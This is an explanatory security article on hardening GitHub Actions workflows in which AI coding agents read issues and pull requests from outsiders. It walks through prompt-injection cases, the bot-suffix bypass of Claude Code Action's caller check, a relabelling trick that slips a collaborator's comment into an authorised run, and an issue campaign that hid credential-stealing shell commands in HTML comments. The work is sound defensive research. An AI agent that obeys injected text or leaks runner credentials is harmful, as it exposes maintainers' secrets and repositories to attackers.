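# Hardening CI workflows that run AI agents on issues and pull requests from outside contributors

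## What happens when an outsider's issue or pull request starts an AI agent?

Continuous integration (CI) means building and testing a software project automatically whenever someone changes it or proposes a change. Many projects on GitHub do this with GitHub Actions, the platform's automation system, which they also use for chores such as labelling bug reports and publishing releases. Since 2025, a growing number have also used it to run AI agents, which are language models with tools such as a shell or a file editor. Maintainers have these agents sort incoming issues or review proposed changes without anyone watching. A hostile contributor can try to exploit this setup, because anyone with an account can write the text that an agent on a public repository reads, and the agent runs on a machine that also holds some of the project's credentials.

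The problem affects more than one platform. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) tested attacks against live workflows, and two of them worked on GitLab and Hugging Face as well as on GitHub. Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, though, as do the terms used here.

A workflow is a plain-text file in the repository, written in YAML, that specifies what the CI system runs and when. Its trigger is the event that starts it, such as a new issue, a comment or a pull request (a proposed change). A workflow contains one or more jobs. Each job runs a list of steps on a runner, a machine that either GitHub or the project provides. A step runs commands or calls an action, which is a ready-made, reusable component. Agent actions run an AI agent, and the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex Action and Google's run-gemini-cli.

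GitHub issues every job a short-lived credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, that lets the job read the repository and, if the workflow's permissions allow it, post comments, change labels or push code. Maintainers can store other credentials, called secrets, in the project's settings, such as a package registry password or the key to a paid AI model. The workflow passes these secrets to the steps that need them.

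An outside contributor is anyone who can open issues, comment and propose changes but has no write access to the repository. They propose changes from a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, by opening a fork pull request.

### From an opened issue to a posted reply

OpenAI's repository for its coding agent, Codex, has contained a workflow that labels new issues. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version as its worked example, which shows the whole chain of events, starting with an outsider's issue.

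When an outsider opens an issue, GitHub creates an event record that includes the issue's title and body, finds the workflow triggered by this event, and starts a runner for the first job. GitHub fills the placeholders in the workflow file's prompt with values from the event record, so the finished prompt consists of the maintainers' instruction to choose labels, followed by whatever the outsider wrote. Codex Action sends this prompt to the model, using an OpenAI key from the project's secrets. The model returns a short structured list of labels, which the first job passes on as its output. A second job reads the list and applies each label through GitHub's command-line tool.

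A workflow that replies to the reporter differs only in its last step, where a script, or the agent itself if it has a tool for commenting, uses the token to post a comment. No maintainer does anything between the outsider's submission and the published reply. In the Codex example, the workflow also sets the action's list of permitted users to a wildcard, so any GitHub user can start the process.

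Text in an outsider's issue or pull request can do harm at two points. It may steer the agent's use of its tools, which Wang and colleagues call Prompt-to-Agent injection, or it may shape agent output that a later script uses without checking, which they call Prompt-to-Script.

A job that reviews a pull request usually starts by copying the repository onto the runner with GitHub's checkout action. Depending on the trigger and the settings, the copy may be the contributor's version. In that case, the agent has access to the contributor's files as well as the contributor's text in its prompt.

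### What GitHub gives the job under each trigger

The trigger determines how much access GitHub gives the job. The table shows the access a job gets when an outside contributor triggers it on a public repository. "Up to write" is the maximum, and the workflow can set the token's permissions lower.

| Trigger | GITHUB_TOKEN | Other secrets | Source of the workflow file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issues` | Up to write | Available | Default branch |
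| `issue_comment` | Up to write | Available | Default branch |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Read-only | Withheld | The pull request's merge commit |
| `pull_request_target` | Up to write | Available | Default branch |
| `workflow_run` | Up to write | Available | Default branch |

The `pull_request` row differs from the others. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this event runs the workflow file from the merge commit, a trial merge of the proposed change into the project, and that the contributor controls what that commit contains when the pull request comes from a fork. An outsider can therefore rewrite the workflow itself. GitHub compensates by making the token read-only, withholding the other secrets and applying approval rules to runs from forks.

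The remaining triggers take the workflow file from the default branch, usually called main, which only people with write access can change. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* says that a comment can trigger a workflow only if its file is on that branch. sisaku-security's *GHSL-2025-091*, a write-up of a flaw in the pymapdl project, stresses that anyone who can comment can start a job with write permission and secrets. The `workflow_run` trigger starts one workflow when another finishes. When GitHub (2020) introduced it, the company suggested having an unprivileged workflow process a pull request and a privileged one pick up the resulting files and post a comment. Those files can come from a fork, so the privileged workflow has to treat them as untrusted.

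These rules are based on the assumption that a job can be trusted if its workflow file can. That assumption is roughly right for a fixed script but much weaker for an agent, because an agent's actions depend on the text it reads, and under every trigger in the table some of that text can come from an outsider.

An agent that needs a model provider's key cannot run on a pull request from a fork under plain `pull_request`, because GitHub withholds the key. In their tests, Isbarov and colleagues had to switch Google's workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` before it could review changes from forks. Maintainers who want automatic review of outsiders' work have the same reason to use `pull_request_target`, the more dangerous trigger.

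GitHub has tightened `pull_request_target` several times since late 2025 to prevent "pwn requests", in which a privileged workflow fetches and runs code from a fork, for instance by building or testing it.

Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken the workflow file for a `pull_request_target` run from the default branch (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). Previously it used the file from the branch the pull request targeted, and an old branch could still hold a vulnerable version that the maintainers had already fixed on main. GitHub also now checks the access rules for environments, which are named groups of secrets, against the reference the run executes instead of the contributor's branch.

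In June 2026, GitHub (2026) made the checkout action refuse by default to fetch a fork's pull request code under `pull_request_target`. The block does not cover `issue_comment` or workflows that fetch the same code with other commands, and a maintainer can switch it off with a setting whose name includes "unsafe". That month, GitHub (2026) also introduced rules that let an organisation restrict which events and people can start workflows.

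A default policy built on those rules blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories that have no applicable event policy of their own. It began in a trial mode that only logged what it would have blocked, and GitHub set 2 December 2026 as the enforcement date for repositories the policy already covers.

These changes help against stolen builds but do little for a project where issues trigger the agent. GitHub's advice for the remaining workflows is also poorly suited to agents. Its documentation tells maintainers to make sure that fetched code is "only ever inspected as data and never executed". That distinction is clear for a compiler or a test runner, but a file can influence what an agent does next as soon as the agent reads it.

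### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text written to make an AI model follow it as an instruction when the model should only read it as data. It works because a language model receives the maintainers' request and the outsider's issue as one sequence of words, with no hard boundary between them. In December 2025, the security company Aikido drew wide attention to the problem in CI with a disclosure it named PromptPwnd.

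Prompt injection resembles an older flaw. *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2* (Lobacevski, 2021) described how text from an issue or a branch name can turn into a command. If a workflow pastes an issue title straight into a shell script, GitHub substitutes the text before the shell starts, so the shell parses the title as part of the script. The attacker has to write valid shell syntax, and the maintainer can prevent the attack completely by passing the title to the script as a variable and quoting it. Prompt injection needs no special syntax, only persuasive wording, and nobody has an equivalent of the quoted variable. When Wang and colleagues built their detection tool, they therefore chose not to count a prompt's warning to ignore injected instructions as a safeguard. They reason that the warning sits in the same natural-language context as the attacker's text.

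How readily a model follows an outsider's instructions depends on where they appear. Isbarov and colleagues distinguish instructions in the body of an issue or pull request, which current models increasingly resist, from those in files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. Agents load these files at the start as guidance from the project, so they treat a version from a fork pull request as if it came from an operator. The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack they rated as high severity. They ran each scenario five times and got the same result every time on GitHub, which suggests that the configuration mattered more than chance variation in the model's answers. Because these are case studies of chosen configurations, they show that the attacks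 work on real infrastructure, but not how often they would work across workflows in general.

An injected issue can cause damage well beyond the issue tracker. In the Clinejection case, one started an attack that spread through the shared build cache into a release workflow and ended in the unauthorised publication of a package. The security company Snyk analysed the case, and Wang and colleagues summarise it.

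### Four conditions for harm

An agent can obey an outsider's instructions without doing any harm. In one part of their study, Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 attack channels in live workflows and compared the results with those of three simulators that researchers use to test agents. In the live workflows, 14 channels succeeded and 55 failed. AgentDojo, the best of the three simulators, classed 10 of the 14 working attacks as safe and 8 of the 55 failures as successes. The other two missed every working attack. The researchers chose the channels to expose such differences, so 14 in 69 does not estimate how often attacks succeed. The results differed because the simulators left out the details of the runner that determined whether an obedient agent could do harm: which credentials are on its disk, what the sandbox hides, and which network addresses the job can reach.

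The writer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In CI, it helps to add who can start the agent and to broaden the other terms, since an attacker may want the agent to change something rather than obtain private data. Harm then requires four conditions, and the attack fails if any one is completely absent: an outsider can start the run, the agent reads the outsider's content, it holds a credential or tool worth abusing, and it can act or send data out.

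The outsider's ability to start a run is the easiest of these to take away. A workflow can check the author's standing in the project before the agent begins, or an approval gate can hold the run until a maintainer has looked at it. Isbarov and colleagues leave approval out of their tests because refusing a run blocks every attack they studied, while approving it leaves the run as exposed as it would be without the gate. Both controls also withhold the agent from newcomers, whose contributions are often the reason the project wanted an agent.

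Exposure to the outsider's content is the hardest to remove, since an agent that triages issues has to read them. Maintainers can limit it by choosing which fields go into the prompt and by loading project guidance files only from the default branch.

Most of the engineering goes into limiting what the agent can access. A read-only token is less useful to an attacker. Splitting the work into an analysis job, where the agent reads, and a write job, which carries out only checked requests, keeps the write credential out of the agent's reach. Tool limits remove the shell or the file editor. Disposable, isolated runners keep the agent away from anything left by other runs and from the organisation's internal network. However, maintainers do not always know what is on the runner. One of the attacks in *GitInject* succeeded because the checkout action had stored a lightly encoded copy of the GITHUB_TOKEN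 in the repository's local configuration, where the agent could read it.

Egress filtering, which restricts the network destinations a job can contact, blocks the job from sending stolen data directly to an attacker's server. But the job still needs access to GitHub, so an agent that can post public comments can publish a stolen token in one. Preventing this requires limits on the agent's tools and a write job that checks each request.

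The scheme fits poorly with attacks that seek only a favourable review of a malicious change. Isbarov and colleagues tested such attacks and counted one as successful when the agent missed the planted fault. A read-only token and a network filter don't prevent this, because no credential leaves the runner and the agent only gives a verdict. That verdict is dangerous if the merge depends on it, but harmless if a human reviewer decides without relying on it.

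### How many projects are exposed

Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's action. These counts measure adoption, but many of the workflows may start only when a maintainer asks, and some may no longer be in use.

The best figure for exposure comes from a study by Wang and colleagues, published in May 2026. They collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and wrote a program, TaintAWI, that reads workflow files without running them. It looks for a path from text that an outsider controls to an agent's prompt, or onward through the agent's output to a script with some power over the repository. It then discards paths blocked by an effective check on the caller or by a maintainer's approval. The program flagged 519 cases,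 and the researchers confirmed 496 of them, or 3.7% of the workflows, as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker.

The percentage is probably too low for workflows that run agents, because Wang and colleagues gathered their sample by searching for users of 1,035 actions that looked AI-related, and 301 of those actions turned out on inspection to involve no language model. Their check of the 519 reports also measured only false alarms, and a program of this kind will miss some cases. However, an attack can still fail on a reachable path, because the model may not follow the injected text. Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers prioritized 187 of these for reporting and had received 26 replies by the time they wrote, with 24 cases accepted or fixed.

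Each project is mostly responsible for its own protection. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions with readable metadata offered any explicit control over who may start them. Use is also heavily concentrated. Claude Code Action alone accounted for 5,212 of the workflows in the sample, so a change in one vendor's defaults could make thousands of repositories more or less exposed at once.

Older weaknesses in the same workflow files are at least as widespread. In 2026, Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a company that sells monitoring and security products, found that 38% of organisations had at least one GitHub workflow that was open to script injection or used a dangerous trigger. This figure is not directly comparable with the 3.7% because it is a share of organisations, each of which may own hundreds of workflows.

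The security company Radware identified at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, most of them posted within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises the account that The Register published in late October. Each post hid a shell command in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display, so a maintainer reading the post in a browser would have seen nothing wrong. The command collected the job's environment variables, where CI systems often keep tokens and keys, and tried to send them to a server the attacker controlled. The targets included the security scanner Trivy, the Homebrew package manager's application catalogue and GitHub's own documentation.

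This was ordinary shell injection. Radware's researchers found the campaign while studying prompt injection, but the posts they described targeted the shell, not an AI model, so the campaign does not show how agents behave under attack. It also seems to have had modest success. In the logs of real runs, the researchers found signs that the command had executed in two cases, and they could not establish whether the attacker gained write access or altered any code.

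The delivery method also applies to agents, because the posts used the same triggers that start triage and review agents. Gabi Nakibly of Radware noted that such a workflow "automatically is triggered within a second", too quickly for a maintainer to delete the post first. Many of the 74 accounts that posted had genuine development histories, so Radware thought the attacker, probably one person, had taken them over. A rule that blocked only new or empty accounts would have let these accounts through.

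## Who should be allowed to start the agent?

An agent that holds a write token or a valuable secret should start only when someone with write access to the repository requests it, and the workflow should confirm that access when the request arrives. Many checks fall short because they test for something similar to write access, such as organisation membership or an earlier merged change. No check of this kind, including one for write access, stops an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account, because it tests only the account. These checks also don't control what the agent reads after it starts, which matters when a maintainer runs it on a stranger's issue.

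### Checks in the workflow file

The simplest check uses the author association, a label that GitHub attaches to every issue, comment and pull request to describe how its author is related to the repository. The label is part of the event record, so a job can test it in a condition:

```yaml
on:
  issue_comment:
    types: [created]
jobs:
  agent:
    if: >-
      contains(fromJSON('["OWNER", "MEMBER", "COLLABORATOR"]'),
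      github.event.comment.author_association)
```

GitHub evaluates the condition before it assigns a runner, so rejecting a comment takes no machine time. Its API defines eight values:

| Value | Who gets it | Write access? |
|---|---|---|
| `OWNER` | The account that owns the repository | Yes |
| `MEMBER` | A member of the organisation that owns the repository | Not necessarily |
| `COLLABORATOR` | Someone the project has invited to the repository | Not necessarily |
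| `CONTRIBUTOR` | Someone who has committed to the repository before | Usually not |
| `FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR` | Someone who has not committed to this repository before | No |
| `FIRST_TIMER` | Someone who has not committed to anything on GitHub before | No |
| `MANNEQUIN` | A placeholder for the unclaimed author of imported content | No |
| `NONE` | Anyone with no recorded association | Usually not |

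A condition that accepts `CONTRIBUTOR` lets anyone who has had a pull request merged into the project start the agent, even if it only fixed a typo. An attacker can get that status with one harmless pull request and use it months later.

Neither `MEMBER` nor `COLLABORATOR` guarantees write access. An organisation can give its members read access by default, so on a large company's public repository, `MEMBER` may include thousands of employees who cannot push to it. On an organisation's repository, an invited collaborator may have only the read role or the triage role, which allows managing issues but not changing code.

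The label can also exclude maintainers. If a maintainer keeps their organisation membership private, GitHub may label them `CONTRIBUTOR` or `NONE`, and the agent ignores them. Adding `CONTRIBUTOR` to the list fixes this for maintainers with that label but also lets in every past contributor. Bots are also hard to classify. A dependency-update bot can become a `CONTRIBUTOR` through its merged commits, while an app installed with write permission may still be `NONE`.

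The event record for a comment contains two of these labels, one for the commenter and one for the person who opened the issue. If a condition checks the issue opener's label instead of the commenter's, any stranger can start the agent by commenting on a maintainer's issue.

A live query avoids most of these problems because it asks GitHub what the caller may do now:

```yaml
jobs:
  check-caller:
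    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          CALLER: ${{ github.event.sender.login }}
        run: |
          level=$(gh api "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/collaborators/$CALLER/permission" --jq .permission)
          [ "$level" = admin ] || [ "$level" = write ]
  agent:
    needs: check-caller
```

The query returns `admin`, `write`, `read` or `none`. GitHub reports the maintain role as `write` and the triage role as `read`. Every account has read access to a public repository, so the script has to check that the result is `admin` or `write`, not just that the query succeeded. If the query fails, the first job fails and the agent does not start. The check adds a short job to each event. It also leaves a failed run in the project's history whenever an outsider comments, unless the maintainers write it to exit without an error.

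A project with few maintainers can list them by name:

```yaml
if: contains(fromJSON('["alice", "bob"]'), github.actor)
```

The list of allowed usernames has to be an array. When `contains` receives a plain string such as `'alice,bob'`, it looks for a substring, so a user called `ali` passes. The list also goes out of date when people leave, and if someone on it renames their account, another person may be able to register the old name. Comparing the numeric `github.actor_id` avoids the renaming problem.

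Some projects use a label on the issue as the signal to start:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]
jobs:
  agent:
    if: github.event.label.name == 'run-agent'
```

Requiring a label before the agent starts lets a maintainer read the issue first. However, GitHub has no setting that reserves a label for maintainers, and anyone with the triage role can apply any label. An issue template can also add a label automatically to whatever a stranger submits. If a separate triage agent picks labels, a hostile issue might trick it into applying this one. That would start the second agent's workflow if the triage agent used a GitHub App's token, but not if it used the ordinary GITHUB_TOKEN, because GitHub does not start new workflows for label changes made with that token. The label therefore works best together with a live check on the account that applied it.

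These conditions restrict outsiders only if outsiders cannot edit them. Under plain `pull_request`, a contributor can delete the condition from the workflow file in their fork, and the project then relies on the read-only token and the absence of secrets for protection. If a project requires an agent's review before merging, pull requests that the agent never examined can also pass the required check, because GitHub counts a job as successful when its condition skips it.

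### Checks built into agent actions

Claude Code Action and Codex Action both make their own check on the caller, and their inputs let maintainers widen it:

```yaml
- uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
  with:
    allowed_non_write_users: "regular-contributor"
    allowed_bots: "our-release-bot"
    github_token: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
```

```yaml
- uses: openai/codex-action@v1
  with:
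    allow-users: "regular-contributor"
```

By default, Claude Code Action runs only for people with write access and rejects bots. The `allowed_non_write_users` input lets other people start it and accepts a list of usernames or a wildcard for everyone. Anthropic's *Security* document for the action labels this input "RISKY" and says it bypasses the action's main security mechanism. The input takes effect only when the workflow supplies its own token. Anthropic tells maintainers to supply the GITHUB_TOKEN, which expires with the job, and never a personal access token, because an attacker could recover a fixed token piece by piece over many runs.

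When a workflow sets this input, the action also tries to remove Anthropic, cloud and GitHub Actions secrets from the environment of the programs that Claude starts. According to the document, this is a best-effort measure that reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't eliminate it.

Codex Action has similar inputs. `allow-users` lists the people who may run it, and `allow-bots` and `allow-bot-users` cover automated accounts. A wildcard in `allow-users` removes the restriction.

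Anthropic also publishes a lower-level action, claude-code-base-action, that does not check who triggered it. A project that switches to it for flexibility has to write its own check.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's own system for running agents in Actions, has stricter defaults. Maintainers describe the task in Markdown, and a compiler produces the workflow file. GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, as it stood in February 2026, gives these settings for roles and forks:

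```yaml
on:
  pull_request:
    types: [opened, synchronize]
    forks: ["trusted-org/*"]
roles: [admin, maintainer, write]
```

The `roles` line shows the default. At the start of each run, the workflow checks the caller's role and cancels itself with a warning if the role is too low. A project can narrow the list for sensitive work or write `roles: all`, which GitHub calls high risk in public repositories. Workflows triggered by `pull_request` reject every fork by default, and the `forks` line in the example makes an exception. To detect forks, the compiler adds a condition that compares the numeric IDs of the two repositories, so the check still works after a repository is renamed.

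The role check applies to issues, pushes and pull requests but not to scheduled runs, which have no outside caller. A nightly triage job can still read every issue that strangers opened during the day. Wang and colleagues reported exposed workflows that included Google's official example of scheduled triage for run-gemini-cli. Google has since fixed the example.

GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available in October 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the product's protections do not cover write permissions that maintainers grant directly or custom jobs they add, so security still depends on each project's configuration.

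### How any bot could start Claude Code Action

In January 2026, the security researcher RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security found that the check in Claude Code Action accepted every bot. The function that checked the caller's permission first looked at the account name. If the name ended in "[bot]", the suffix GitHub gives to apps, the function approved the caller without looking up its permission (RyotaK, 2026, *Poisoning Claude Code*).

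The code was based on the assumption that a repository's administrators had installed any app that could act there, which is false for public repositories. Anyone can create a GitHub App, install it on their own repository and use its token to open an issue in someone else's public repository, just as an ordinary user can. The administrators of the target repository do not have to install the app or even know about it.

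The attack worked in agent mode, which runs a fixed prompt whenever the chosen event occurs. It failed in tag mode, where Claude responds when someone mentions it, because only that mode had a second check that the caller was a human user.

Anthropic used agent mode to triage issues in its own Claude Code repository. RyotaK showed that a hostile issue could lead the agent to expose credentials from the runner. An attacker could then exchange those credentials for a token with write access to the repository's code and workflows. Claude Code Action's own repository had a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used that version.

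Anthropic fixed the bypass on 16 January, four days after the report, by adding the human-user check to agent mode. RyotaK, who published the details in June, says version 1.0.94 contains the fixes for this and related problems. Projects that pin the action to an older version remain exposed.

The November 2025 version of the *Security* documentation already said that bots could not trigger the action by default, so a maintainer who read it carefully and kept the default settings would have been wrong about who could start the agent. Testing the workflow from an unprivileged user account would not have revealed the flaw either, because it let only apps through.

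The current document also warns that Claude Code Action does not check the repository permissions of bots that maintainers put on the `allowed_bots` list, and that these bots need not be installed on the repository. If the list uses a wildcard, any app on GitHub can start the agent on a public repository whose workflow responds to issues or comments. Listing bots by name limits this to apps the project knows, but a listed bot may still pass on text from strangers, for example by copying support requests into issues.

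### The example workflow that admitted everyone

RyotaK also found that attackers didn't need the bot bypass for many of these projects. Projects that copied Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage also copied its `allowed_non_write_users` setting, which was a wildcard. A comment in the example explained that triage required the wildcard if people without write access were to open issues.

Anthropic's document recommends the setting only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as those that label issues. RyotaK argues that even these are unsafe. Permission to write to issues also allows editing other people's issues. The job also needs an Anthropic API key, which is valuable in itself. At the time, the action published a summary of each run on a page that anyone could read, so the agent could leak a secret without using any tool that posts to GitHub.

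These weaknesses allowed an outsider to move from the triage workflow to a more powerful one in the same repository. The attacker would first get the triage agent to reveal its token in the public summary. The attacker would then wait for a trusted user to open an issue that mentioned Claude, and use the token to edit that issue before the second agent read it. The second workflow's check passed because a trusted user had opened the issue. The second agent could obtain a token with write access to the code.

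A caller check on the privileged workflow is therefore only as good as the other workflows that can change what its agent reads.

RyotaK reported this configuration on 17 January. A month later, before the public disclosure, an attacker exploited a similar one in the Clinejection attack on the coding agent Cline. Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, restricted the arguments its triage agent could pass to GitHub's command-line tool, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. It made these changes in several rounds between February and April, as RyotaK found ways around some of the fixes.

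Projects can catch the risky setting before it reaches the main branch. *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, February 2026) added a check to a repository's CI that comments on pull requests that introduce or change `allowed_non_write_users`, asking for a security review. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* describes a similar check in a workflow scanner, which reports the wildcard as a high-severity problem. It also notes that letting anyone start the agent lets anyone use up the project's model quota, even if nothing leaks.

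RyotaK advises against using `allowed_non_write_users` at all, citing about 50 reports made to Anthropic of ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Anthropic still supports the setting for narrow uses. They disagree mostly about how far to trust the agent's internal restrictions, and RyotaK's record of bypassing them is a good reason not to rely on them. A project that lets anyone start its agent should assume that an attacker can steal anything the job can access, including the API key.

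### The caller and the author can be different people

Suppose a stranger opens an issue and a maintainer comments asking the agent to investigate. The maintainer's comment triggers the run, so every check described above passes. The agent then reads the stranger's issue and any comments by other strangers. The checks confirm that a maintainer wanted the run, but the text the agent reads may still be hostile.

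A maintainer who reads the issue before starting the agent reduces the risk, but may miss text hidden in HTML comments. An agent that fetches the raw issue still receives that text. Anthropic says that Claude Code Action strips HTML comments, invisible characters and text hidden in several other ways. Anthropic also warns that new hiding techniques may appear, and recommends looking at the raw text before calling the agent.

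A project can restrict whose content the agent reads, as well as who can start it. Claude Code Action's `include_comments_by_actor` input passes on comments only from listed accounts. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a "lockdown" mode in which the tool that fetches GitHub content returns only items by people with push access. According to the February 2026 documentation, lockdown switched on automatically in public repositories if the project gave that tool a custom token, but stayed off with the default GITHUB_TOKEN. These filters suit an agent that works on the maintainers' own tasks, but are no use for one that has to read bug reports from strangers.

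An issue's author can also edit it after the maintainer has looked at it, even in the seconds between the maintainer's comment and the agent's first read. An agent that reads the issue from the event record gets the text as it stood when the event occurred, but one that fetches it from GitHub gets the latest version, including any later edits.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainers' prompt, but unless a rule rejects later edits, the issue's author can replace the text after a maintainer has approved it.

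Claude Code Action has such a rule, but the security company CodeAnt AI found a way around it in version 1.0.185. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes the flaw, which affected workflows started by applying a label. The action checked the permission of the person who had applied the label in the original event. It then searched the issue's history for the latest use of the same label to decide which comments were too recent to include, but didn't check who had applied the label that time.

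A collaborator with the triage role could not start the agent directly. But once a maintainer had applied the label, the collaborator could post a comment, remove the label and apply it again. The action used the time of the relabelling as its cutoff, so it passed the new comment to the agent that the maintainer had authorised.

CodeAnt tested this with the action's real code, simulated GitHub responses and a local repository. The maintainer's task asked Claude to copy a value from the discussion into a file. When the collaborator moved the cutoff, Claude wrote the collaborator's value to the file, then committed and pushed it. When the label event came only from the maintainer, the action excluded the comment and Claude wrote nothing. The results were the same in three consecutive runs.

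The comment contained only a false value and no instructions, so even a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would have made the same change. The attack works only with a label trigger, a collaborator who has the triage role, the right timing and a task that uses the new text. Anthropic rated it high severity. As of 24 August 2026, CodeAnt knew of no confirmed fix.

Jha mainly recommends using the same event to authorise the run and to set the cutoff after which new text is excluded. If the action must search the history, it should at least require that the same person caused the authorising event and the event that sets the cutoff. Until a fix is available, Jha advises projects to restrict who can apply the trigger label and to have someone review whatever the agent pushes before other automation uses it.

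### How many workflows check the caller

Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach an agent's prompt and cause harm if nothing blocked the caller. An effective guard protected 362 of them, or 41%. Of those 362, 306 relied only on the guard built into the action, 27 relied only on a check the maintainers had written, and 29 had both.

Few maintainers, then, add a check of their own, and most of the protection comes from the defaults of a few actions. Among the ten most widely used actions, only Claude Code Action and Codex Action offered any control over callers. The study's counts for individual actions show how much seems to depend on this:

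| Action | Workflows in the sample | Confirmed exploitable | Share | Built-in caller check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
| run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

The pattern fits the idea that a restrictive default protects people who never think about it. But projects use these actions for different work, so this is not a controlled comparison. For instance, GitHub's ai-inference only sends a prompt to a model and returns text, and many projects use it to summarise new issues, which strangers are meant to be able to trigger. The two Anthropic actions are more comparable because both run Claude Code. The one without a caller check had a rate about 35 times higher, although its users may also be more likely to build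 unusual workflows.

The 41% figure probably overstates how many of these workflows are safe. The study counts a guard as effective if it keeps an outsider from starting the agent, but a maintainer can still start a guarded agent on a hostile issue.

Of the 496 workflows that the researchers confirmed as exploitable, 429 took in the title or body of an issue, and only 24 took in a comment or review. Comments are easier to protect because a project can reasonably expect a maintainer to write the comment that calls the agent, whereas automatic triage is meant to respond to issues from anyone.

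### Rules outside the workflow file

All the checks so far depend on each workflow being correct. GitHub's workflow execution protections let administrators set rules for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. GitHub applies these rules before any run begins. Actor rules specify who can trigger workflows, by username, repository role or app, with separate entries for Copilot and Dependabot. Event rules specify which events can trigger them. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, a central rule overrides a mistake in any single workflow file.

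GitHub introduced the feature as a public preview in June 2026 to separate permission to contribute code from permission to run CI. Previously, anyone with write access could trigger workflows. An organisation can now let a colleague push code without letting them start an agent that holds a deployment key.

The feature became generally available on 17 September. According to Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, that release added rules for individual workflow files, reports on what the rules block, and an interface for managing them from scripts. The rules for individual files matter most for agents because they let a project restrict its agent workflow to maintainers and leave the ordinary tests open to all contributors, which a rule for the whole repository could not do. Administrators can also run a rule in "evaluate" mode to see what it would block,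 but GitHub's documentation lists this option only for its Enterprise Cloud plan.

The default block on `pull_request_target` uses the same system. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced a one-month delay in enforcement and two two-hour trial periods in November, when affected workflows would fail with an explanation. A project that needs the trigger can allow it for a specific workflow file. If that file runs an agent, the exception restores the access to secrets that the default was meant to remove, so the agent still needs a check on who starts it.

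An actor rule has the same weakness as a condition in the workflow, because it checks who triggered the run, not who wrote the text. Its advantage is that neither a contributor who can edit workflow files nor a maintainer who copies an unsafe example can remove it.

### What a strict check costs

For pull request reviews, a strict check mainly delays newcomers, who have to wait for a maintainer to start the agent or review the change personally. Regular contributors get reviews at once if the project lists them by name, in `allowed_non_write_users` or `allow-users`, or accepts forks from an organisation it trusts. Each listed name is one more account that an attacker could take over, but a short list exposes the project far less than a wildcard. Maintainers can also admit newcomers by approving individual runs.

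An issue triage agent that responds only to people with write access ignores most of the bug reports it was meant to sort. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two vendors whose actions come with a caller check, both ran into this problem in their own repositories. Anthropic opened the check to everyone for triage in the Claude Code repository, and OpenAI did the same for the labeller in the Codex repository. Their engineers presumably understood the setting better than most users do, so other projects will probably keep making the same choice. The triage agent then has to be safe even when a hostile stranger starts it, which depends on what its CI job can access.

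## What does maintainer approval before a run protect against?

A project that doesn't want to exclude newcomers can have a maintainer approve each of their runs. GitHub has a built-in approval setting for fork pull requests, but it protects few agents because it doesn't apply to the triggers that give an outsider's run access to secrets. A maintainer-applied label or a protected environment can cover those triggers. None of these approval methods limits what the agent does once it starts, so each depends on how well the maintainer reviews the contribution.

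### GitHub's approval setting for forks

GitHub (2021) introduced the gate in April of that year to fight cryptomining. Attackers were opening pull requests from forks to run mining code on other projects' CI machines, and the abuse could lead GitHub to block the project's own account. GitHub began to penalise the account that hosted the fork instead, and made first-time contributors wait for approval from someone with write access. In July, GitHub (2021) gave maintainers more control over who has to wait. GitHub's current documentation lists three levels for public repositories:

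| Setting | Whose runs wait for approval |
|---|---|
| First-time contributors who are new to GitHub | People who are new to GitHub and have never had a commit or pull request merged into the repository |
| First-time contributors (the default) | Anyone who has never had a commit or pull request merged into the repository |
| All external contributors | Anyone who is not a member or owner of the repository or a member of its organisation |

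At the first two levels, a contributor who has had one change merged never needs approval again. GitHub warns that a typo fix is enough, even if it gets in as part of someone else's pull request. Researchers used this route in 2023 before they broke into PyTorch's self-hosted runners. At the weakest level, an attacker who has taken over an established account doesn't even need a merged change. The strictest level requires approval for every run by an outside contributor, even a regular one with a hundred merged changes.

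GitHub holds a run if either the pull request's author or the person whose action triggered the event needs approval. When GitHub launched this requirement, each new commit needed a new approval. If nobody responds, GitHub deletes the waiting run after 30 days.

### Triggers that the setting does not cover

The setting applies to workflows that run in the context of a fork's pull request. Other events start their workflows at once:

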